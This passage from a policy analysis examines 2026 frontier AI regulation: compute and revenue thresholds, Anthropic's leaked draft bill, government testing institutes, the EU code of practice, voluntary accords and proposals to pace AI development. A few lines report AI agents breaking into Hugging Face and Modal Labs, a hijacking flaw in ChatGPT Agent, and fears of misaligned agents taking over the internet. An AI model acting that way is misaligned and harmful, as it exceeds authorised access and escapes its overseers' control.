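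Congress was considering its own version, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act. The draft would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

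### Three invented developers

Anthropic's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Anthropic's threshold would therefore cover about 18 models instead of three. Both counts are probably too low, because developers often keep their training compute secret. None of the three models above 10^26 is Anthropic's, although Anthropic accepts that SB 53 applies to it.

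The tests for revenue and research spending then remove most smaller developers. Consider three invented companies:

- The leader is an American company that trained its best model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $10 billion on AI research.
- The startup is also American. It trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, has $80 million in revenue and spends $150 million on research.
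- The foreign lab publishes its model's weights. It used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, has $200 million in revenue and spends $600 million on research.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Covered | Covered under any likely definition | Probably qualifies, but may decline |
| Startup | Exempt | Exempt if Congress copies California's thresholds; otherwise unclear | Qualifies only if the NSA rates its model highly at hacking, and may decline |
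| Foreign lab | Exempt | Exempt if Congress copies California's thresholds; federal agencies may still be unable to use its model | Could qualify, but has little reason to volunteer |

The startup and the foreign lab both exceed Anthropic's compute threshold but fall short on revenue and research spending. Only the leader would have to hire an evaluator or face a blocked release. Anthropic's rule would therefore put the leader at a disadvantage to both rivals on direct costs.

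OpenAI's blueprint sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear which developers would have to submit models. It calls the state laws the foundation for federal legislation, which suggests a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. But it also says that CAISI should evaluate "the most capable" models. If Congress defined those by their abilities, an efficient startup could need an evaluation when a less efficient one with a larger training run did not.

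### What changes as training gets cheaper

Training gets cheaper as the price per FLOP falls and as developers find methods that need fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability.

If the price of computing halves every two years and the startup keeps spending the same amount on its largest training run, its newest model would pass 10^26 FLOP in four to five years. SB 53's lighter duties would then apply to the startup, but Anthropic's framework would still exempt it if its revenue and research spending had not grown. The financial tests keep Anthropic's compute threshold from covering more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

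Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let models with dangerous abilities fall below the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. The leader's current model took 15 times as much compute as the startup's, so the startup could match it in about four years without a larger training run. If computing also got cheaper, it would need a little over two and a half years. The foreign lab would need just under two.

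By then the leader would presumably have a better model, so the startup and the foreign lab might still be behind. But if the leader's 2026 model could help someone make a pathogen, an equally capable 2028 model probably could too. Both smaller developers would remain exempt, and the foreign lab could not recall its weights.

This has arguably happened already. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models with a training run a third the size of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic acknowledged the problem, proposing that an agency review the criteria at least once a year and saying that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. LawAI similarly recommends compute as a first filter, alongside capability evaluations and regular updates. CSIS notes that the European AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, which places it under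 the strictest duties.

Updating the threshold this way would tie the rule more closely to risk, but it would also shift some of the burden from the leader to its challengers. If an evaluation cost $2 million, it would take 2.5% of the startup's revenue and 0.01% of the leader's. A rule that exempts small firms today may stop exempting them just as their models become good enough to compete.

### Amodei's claim about smaller rivals

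In August, Amodei claimed in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker that Anthropic's proposals slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. As evidence, he said that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" any company below a certain level of revenue or training costs.

SB 53's revenue threshold applies only to its main duties, so a company with low revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP still owes the lighter ones. Only a developer below the compute threshold is completely exempt. The federal draft is more lenient toward small companies because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, it adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer.

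The statement is closer to the truth for SB 1047, which exempted developers whose training runs cost less than its thresholds. But the bill had no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a startup that had an expensive training run and no revenue. Amodei also said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. The request closest to that objection in Anthropic's July 2024 letter to lawmakers concerned the minimum cost for fine-tuned models.

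These errors make no difference to the invented startup, which both laws would exempt at its current size. They matter more for a well-funded challenger, such as a new lab that spends $1.2 billion a year on research, has no revenue and trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties on this lab, while Anthropic's framework would impose the full set. Fines tied to revenue would be less of a threat to the lab, but a blocked release could ruin it.

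Anthropic's framework is also more certain to cover Meta than SB 53 is. Meta's largest published training run falls between the two compute thresholds, and the company spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Meta is not a small competitor, but it is a rival that has often published its models' weights. Amodei's claim therefore holds for startups, but some challengers would face heavier duties under Anthropic's plan than under SB 53, which Anthropic had already supported.

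As another example, Amodei said that the tests Anthropic has urged on CAISI and the White House are stricter for models at the frontier than for those behind it, and that this helps developers that are catching up. If a leader is six months ahead and has to wait 30 days before each release, a follower that can release immediately is only five months behind in the market. The leader's technical advantage shrinks less if its own researchers can use the new model during the wait.

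Critics dispute that Anthropic's approach helps open-weight developers. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued in July that the company opposed a ban on open-weight models but "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The June framework would not cover the hypothetical foreign lab, so this objection has more force against Anthropic's later call to test every sufficiently capable model. Sacks's complaint that developers would queue for government approval does not apply to the startup either, because it would have nothing to submit.

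Amodei also argued more broadly that AI concentrates power mainly because larger training runs produce better models, regardless of the law. He thinks fair institutions can counteract this, much as courts protect weak people better than mob justice does. If he is right about scale, a size exemption will do little to help a startup reach the frontier, because it removes the small cost of compliance but not the enormous cost of computing.

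### From framework to draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. By then Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft. Anthropic had based its bill on the June framework, but several provisions were weaker.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework had mentioned lawsuits as one option, alongside letting the agency act directly.

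The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

The draft would also have displaced SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. In its framework, Anthropic had wanted evaluators to prove their independence and an agency to keep the rules up to date. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a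 safe model. Hashim found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, though better on security and on models that escape their developer's control.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on preemption, which he called "not precise enough", so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The damage thresholds came from California law, and the new blocking power would not replace export controls. Cimino defended the role of the courts, comparing it with emergency orders on workplace safety, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that an AI catastrophe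 may be irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

Most of the provisions that critics attacked would have lightened the burden on OpenAI and Google as much as on Anthropic. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would more likely want a strong blocking power that its own models could survive. The draft fits a simpler kind of regulatory capture, in which a regulated company writes mild rules for its whole industry. Hashim attributed the draft's mildness to self-protection by a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". After the June export order, Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary treatment, but the limits it proposed would also have protected any other developer whose model really was dangerous.

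## Developers' role in standards bodies and government testing institutes

The rules for evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill matter because safety laws rarely specify which tests a developer must run or what counts as passing. A company that helps decide this can benefit from a law without changing its text.

Suppose a town requires taxi drivers to prove they know the streets. The examiners ask the largest taxi company for advice, and it suggests routes from the railway station, where its drivers wait for passengers. Every driver takes the same exam, but those who work in the suburbs need weeks of study and the company's drivers need none. The company may have given honest advice, since those are the routes it knows best.

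An AI developer can benefit similarly if the tests fit methods it already uses. It may also learn the test questions early, or win customers who treat a government test as an endorsement.

### Testing agreements, technical papers and staff

The US institute now called CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also cover early versions of models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

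These agreements are voluntary on both sides, so a startup can't insist on one. That would matter more if Congress adopted OpenAI's plan for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. If a developer needed six weeks to set up secure access for the testers the first time and one week each time after, a newcomer's first model would reach the market five weeks later than an experienced competitor's, even with tests of the same length.

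A government can also be a customer of the company it tests. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered the exchange of technical information with the government's testing institute, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and possible investment in British data centres. An official who wants that investment may not welcome a test result that embarrasses OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum works further from government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and building safeguards. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, so a startup that doesn't develop them can read the papers but has no vote on their contents.

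The Forum's papers are voluntary, but an official who must define "appropriate testing" will look for an existing description. If the only detailed one comes from six large companies, their practices can become requirements for all developers, much as leading developers' protocols could have become the standard that courts applied under SB 1047.

People also move between the labs and the institutes. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. A tester who trained at OpenAI may find its methods natural even without any loyalty to the company, and one who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy people there. At first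 the institutes had little choice but to hire from the leading labs, because most people who knew how to test these models had learned there.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it does not set out how, so the European Commission's AI Office organized the writing of a code of practice. Work began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, publishers and campaign groups. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the four working groups. They published three drafts, and the final code appeared in July 2025.

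The participants did not have equal access. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl reported that the Commission had invited model developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to submit questions through an online tool and vote for one another's questions with emoji. The two groups also objected that Wavestone, one of the consultancies helping to run the process, was a commercial partner of Microsoft.

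Part of this inequality came from the AI Act, which allows the AI Office to invite developers "to participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society groups and independent experts may "support the process". A practical reason for the difference is that developers know which measures are workable. But they also know which measures would be expensive, and they can more easily present those as unworkable in a workshop without their critics.

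The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in December 2024, required every covered developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, published in March 2025, made discrimination optional and kept assessment compulsory for only four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act called this approach "dangerous" and "undemocratic". The final code partly met their objection by requiring developers to consider threats to fundamental rights when they draw up their own lists of further risks.

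Developers lobbied for a narrower code, and the final version was narrower. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence establishes that they had privileged access, but not how much that access changed the text, because the chairs also heard from safety researchers who cared most about the four risks that stayed on the list. The shorter list reduced the work for every covered developer, including recent arrivals, so it is poor evidence that developers were trying to hurt rivals.

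The final code normally requires developers to have independent evaluators test a model, but it exempts a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model" that has already passed an assessment. The developer must know the reference model well, which the code presumes if the developer built that model or has full access to it, including the weights.

If Google releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed, it can use the larger model as its reference and avoid another outside evaluation. A newcomer with an equally safe model of the same size has no earlier model of its own and can't inspect Google's, so it has to hire evaluators unless a suitable open-weight model exists. The exemption is sensible because repeating an evaluation for every minor release would waste scarce experts' time, but it saves money mainly for companies with earlier models.

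### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code, as did more than a dozen much smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

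Meta attended the developers' workshops but refused to sign the code, so privileged access did not guarantee a text that a company liked. Meta must still comply with the Act. A developer that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it complies through "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with the code and explains the differences. It has also said that such developers may receive more requests for information and model access. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

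In practice, even companies that rejected the code are measured against it. Signatories can follow a known list of measures, but other developers have to persuade officials that their own measures work as well. Meta can afford lawyers to make that case. A small developer with an unusual method of reducing risk would find it harder, although the code's safety chapter applies to so few companies that it affects hardly any startups yet.

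The same question arises with technical standards, which will eventually replace the code as the easiest way to show compliance. Separate European committees are writing standards for high-risk uses of AI. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the main committee, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. Anyone with relevant expertise can apply through a national standards body, but membership takes months of unpaid meetings. Microsoft can assign an employee to attend more easily than a ten-person startup, which would lose a tenth of its staff.

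### Three arrangements from 2026

American developers had more room to design their own oversight in 2026 because Congress had passed no federal law on frontier models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July, US officials were negotiating release standards with the companies they would apply to. Three other arrangements gave developers a say in who would check their work.

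| | Inside | Outside | How a newcomer gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and the evaluators it admits | Developers that have not volunteered; evaluators without an invitation | A developer finds qualified evaluators and gives them access; an evaluator needs a company's consent |
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers | Anyone can adopt the controls, but joining the companies' meetings probably takes an invitation |
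| Hassabis's standards body | Experts, frontier labs, government and open-source representatives | Developers whose models fall below the benchmarks | Build a model that meets the benchmarks |

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with ongoing access like that of employees, and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

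As long as Anthropic hosts evaluators voluntarily, it bears most of the burden. Evaluators inside the company can see failures that a test of the finished model would miss, and competitors face no such scrutiny. A legal requirement would spread the burden, but Anthropic, as the first developer to host evaluators, would already have helped decide what they examine and how they report it. Competitors might then have to reorganize their work to fit a routine developed at Anthropic.

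Amodei's precedent is banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent is awkward because those supervisors can come to see the bank's problems as the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim found that staff were too deferential to the banks, and one interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this danger and also stop any single developer's routine from becoming the standard. But rotation would require many more qualified people than there are now, and every developer under such a rule would be competing for them.

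On September 29 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the others. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

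Much of the accord came from one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped gather support. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

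Meta refused a European code that regulators can use against it and, fourteen months later, wrote an American one with no penalties or timetable. This suggests that Meta objected less to audits than to somebody else enforcing them. But in Kaplan's statement, Meta complained about the European code's scope and legal uncertainty. A short voluntary accord has limited scope and creates little legal uncertainty, which could also explain the difference.

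The signatories would have to change little to adopt the four layers. Google, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, so they already need independent directors on an audit committee, and most of the signatories already test their models. A startup whose board consists of two founders and an investor would have to recruit new directors. It can ignore the accord for now, but the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and according to the text, laws may eventually codify the measures. If Congress started from those standards, six companies would have written the first draft of a law that also applied to their challengers.

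The government's part is still vague. Trump suggested that about ten people might watch over the enterprise and said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee it, Rugaber and colleagues reported. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he named no potential members. Outsiders could learn more about the group's likely sympathies from whether startups, open-weight developers or critics of the industry get seats than from the accord.

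Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the most detailed of these proposals in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body to test frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that polices those firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

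Hassabis's plan appears easier on newcomers than the real FINRA. A new brokerage firm must apply to FINRA before it opens for business, and a decision can take six months. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer needs no permission to start. Its models are exempt until they reach certain scores on the body's benchmarks, and the same scores apply to open and closed models from any country. A startup is therefore exempt until its models match the leaders'.

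A newer lab that catches up with the established ones would face tests they had helped to design, since Hassabis wants the standards body he proposes to develop its first tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs". The established labs would also provide most of the body's money. If they could withdraw it, the body might hesitate to fail one of their models. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Hassabis expects the body to write its own secret tests eventually, so that labs can't train their models to pass them. That would remove most of the established labs' head start, but he gives no date for it.

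The board's makeup also matters. In his text, Hassabis promises seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives without saying how many, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he envisions an independent majority. A new body could copy FINRA, whose board has a majority of public members and reserves some of the industry's seats for small firms. Hassabis also expects frontier status to bring prestige, which could help a newcomer that passes the tests but would make customers warier of a developer whose models are too small to qualify for them.

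Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order to create one had stalled. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argued that such a body's success would depend on its design. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) used the example of finance to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

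### Why governments work so closely with developers

An institute that did not work with the leading labs would know very little about the most important models. It can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking, as CAISI has done, but an unreleased closed model exists only on its developer's computers. A serious test may also need a version without safeguards, or details of how the safeguards work, which only the developer can supply.

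Such access can be uncomfortable for the developer. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The thoroughness of the testing suggests that CAISI was not merely doing the company a favour.

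But the episode also left OpenAI with a safer product, thanks to expert work by a public agency. A startup without an agreement might have had to pay for the same work or leave the flaw for criminals to find. Testing burdens a developer when the tester publishes the result or can delay a release, but it is closer to a service when the developer hears first and can fix the problem quietly.

Published testing methods are available to all developers. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which lets a small developer run many of the same kinds of test as a large one. The Frontier Model Forum's papers offer some of the same benefit, since newcomers can read them instead of rediscovering what the leading labs learned at great expense. This weakens the claim that the labs keep testing methods to themselves, but it does not answer the worry that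 the methods suit the labs that wrote them, which are already prepared to use them.

The UK institute has also said that it does not certify models as safe. A developer gains less from being tested if customers take this statement seriously, but they may disregard it, because a company can truthfully advertise that government experts examined its model without mentioning what they found.

### What evidence of an advantage would look like

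If insiders got easier treatment, governments would approve their models faster than a newcomer's models of similar risk. The best evidence on timing, from the summer of 2026, covers two insiders, with no newcomer to compare them with. Axios reported that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its Mythos and Fable models after the June export order. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at launch, then released it publicly after further negotiation and testing.

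Those cases are evidence against the idea that developers simply receive favours for working with government testing institutes. Anthropic had been working with the US institute for almost two years when the government froze its best models overnight. OpenAI may have benefited from its contacts, because it saw what had happened to Anthropic and negotiated in advance. A startup without contacts in the Commerce Department might have found that harder.

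Tests built around one company's products would be more direct evidence. The closest example is Hassabis's proposal, which would have assessments check that developers watermark AI-generated images. Google launched its own watermarking tool, SynthID, in 2023, so it would need to do almost nothing new to pass. Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read. Most leading models already do so in some form, but a developer experimenting with models that reason without words would have to change its design or fail. Both checks have a plausible safety purpose, and nobody has adopted either as a condition of release, so they show only how an advantage could arise.

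Early access to the test questions would be another sign. A developer has had such access to a commercial benchmark, but no one has shown that this has happened with a government safety test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company had announced a record score. Epoch held back some problems as a check, and Hassabis proposes the same remedy for safety tests.

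The European code offers evidence that developers influenced the form of the rules. Its safety chapter requires each developer to write a framework with risk levels and matching safeguards, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done before drafting began. As with SB 53, most of the new work therefore fell on developers without a framework. However, the drafters had few other examples to work from, and Meta refused to sign even though it had its own framework.

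Staff moves between labs and institutes are public, but no known decision by CAISI or the British institute has favoured a tester's former or future employer. That is weak reassurance, because most of what the institutes tell developers is confidential. Outsiders could start to check for favouritism if the institutes published when each developer submitted a model, when testing ended and any questions the developer had seen beforehand.

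## Proposals to slow the leading developers

Most rules that developers have backed concern how they test, report on or release a model. In the summer of 2026, some developers also began asking for limits on how fast they build new models. Such limits would bind the companies that requested them more visibly than any testing or reporting requirement, because the leaders would have to slow down first. But limits on what firms may do can also raise their profits, and limits on development speed can keep slower competitors behind.

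### The July letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that process.

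The letter's signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company accepts that the world may one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement".

Signing placed no burden on these companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". They proposed no limit, trigger or deadline, so the letter does not show who would bear the burden of a slowdown. The letter is better evidence of what the signatories feared. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs.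 Altman said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei argued that developers should slow down now, citing AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face attack, which had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

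Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted frontier developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones. He did not want developers to stop training models, and he gave no figure for the limits. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella endorsed the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Huang dissented.

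Amodei quantified part of the plan on November 30. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Researchers would have to use an older model in the meantime. A government agency could lengthen the wait, which is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one that helps to build the next one faster.

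He also proposed capability thresholds. If a model reached one without matching improvements in safety and security, the government could block its training or deployment. Parekh notes that all of this would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The November outline would bind Anthropic more tightly than the draft bill that leaked in October. The government could block releases, internal use and training through a "well-defined administrative process" instead of having to persuade a court (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Unlike the draft, however, the outline still has to be turned into a bill before Congress could enact it.

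### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

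After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work during that time. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to continue them.

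The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much such measures would slow AI development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's computer model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work; 37 days for superintelligence |
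| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland, who reported the group's figures, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. A waiting period does more because it affects every new AI model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his proposed wait would add a few months. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since they come from the same model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

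Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic can use the time to improve its methods, and the model it starts in January should be better than the one it would have started in November. The pause on releases costs Anthropic revenue more directly, since it cannot sell a model it has not released.

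### How a limit can raise profits

In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often control pollution by limiting quantities when most economists would rather tax it. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, they answered that the regulated firms prefer quantity limits and have the political means to get them. A tax takes money from every firm, while a limit on output raises the product's price by making it scarcer, and the firms keep the extra money.

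Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units they sell. If two of the firms sell 50 units between them, the third earns q × (50 − q) from selling q units, so it earns the most when q is 25. All three are in the same position, so each sells 25. The price is 25, and each firm earns 625.

Now the government limits each firm to 20 units. Total sales fall to 60, the price rises to 40, and each firm earns 800. Every firm would like to sell more, so the rule binds all three, but it also raises their profits. Customers pay 60% more per unit and get 20% fewer units. With a quota of 10, the price would rise to 70 and each firm would earn 700, still more than without a quota.

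The gain disappears if a fourth firm enters without a quota. With the other three selling a total of 60, the newcomer does best by selling 20. The price drops to 20, and each quota-holder earns 400, the same as if four firms competed with no quota. Buchanan and Tullock's argument therefore depends on something keeping newcomers out.

Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in the original article's analysis of how equal quotas would affect two consumers with different demand. The error concerns consumers, so it does not undermine the argument about firms' profits.

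A slowdown in AI would limit how fast products improve rather than how many units a firm sells. Developers could still gain if they charged for their current models for longer or spent less on racing each other. But they would have to wait for the income from better models, a loss that the three firms in the example do not face. The delay would also harm other people. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, even a few months' delay could lead to many deaths.

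Economists have used share prices to test whether regulation benefits the companies it covers, since prices should rise if investors expect a rule to increase profits. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, studied American limits on cotton dust in textile mills and a 1973 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to build new smelters in areas with clean air. The affected companies gained value in both cases. The smelter decision shows more clearly how this can happen, because existing smelters could keep operating while potential competitors faced a new obstacle.

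*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, a later study of share prices, weakens the finding on cotton dust. It found that investors expected the rules to hurt the industry or make no difference, and it found no advantage for larger firms. Regulation can protect firms, but a rule's form alone does not prove that it does.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Investors may have expected a slower race to be more profitable, or they may equally have been relieved that the company was taking security seriously. The shares may also have been recovering, since they had fallen below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading in one company is much weaker evidence than either study of cotton dust.

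### How a limit can freeze a lead

The quota example treats all established firms alike. In AI, one developer is usually ahead, so it matters whether a rule slows only the leader.

Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 70. Without a rule, both gain 8 points a month, so the gap stays at 30. If a rule limits only the leader to 5 points a month, the follower catches up in 10 months, when both score 150.

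If the limit applies to every developer that scores above 90, the follower needs two and a half months to reach 90, by which time the leader is at 112.5. Both then gain 5 points a month, so the gap stays at 22.5 points.

That gap is smaller than the original 30 points, but the follower takes longer to cover it. Before the rule, the follower reached any given score 3.75 months after the leader (30 divided by 8). Under the rule, it does so 4.5 months after the leader (22.5 divided by 5). This makes the leader harder to replace for a customer who wants the best model available.

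The table shows which version of the limit each proposal resembles.

| Proposal | Who would slow down | Closest version |
|---|---|---|
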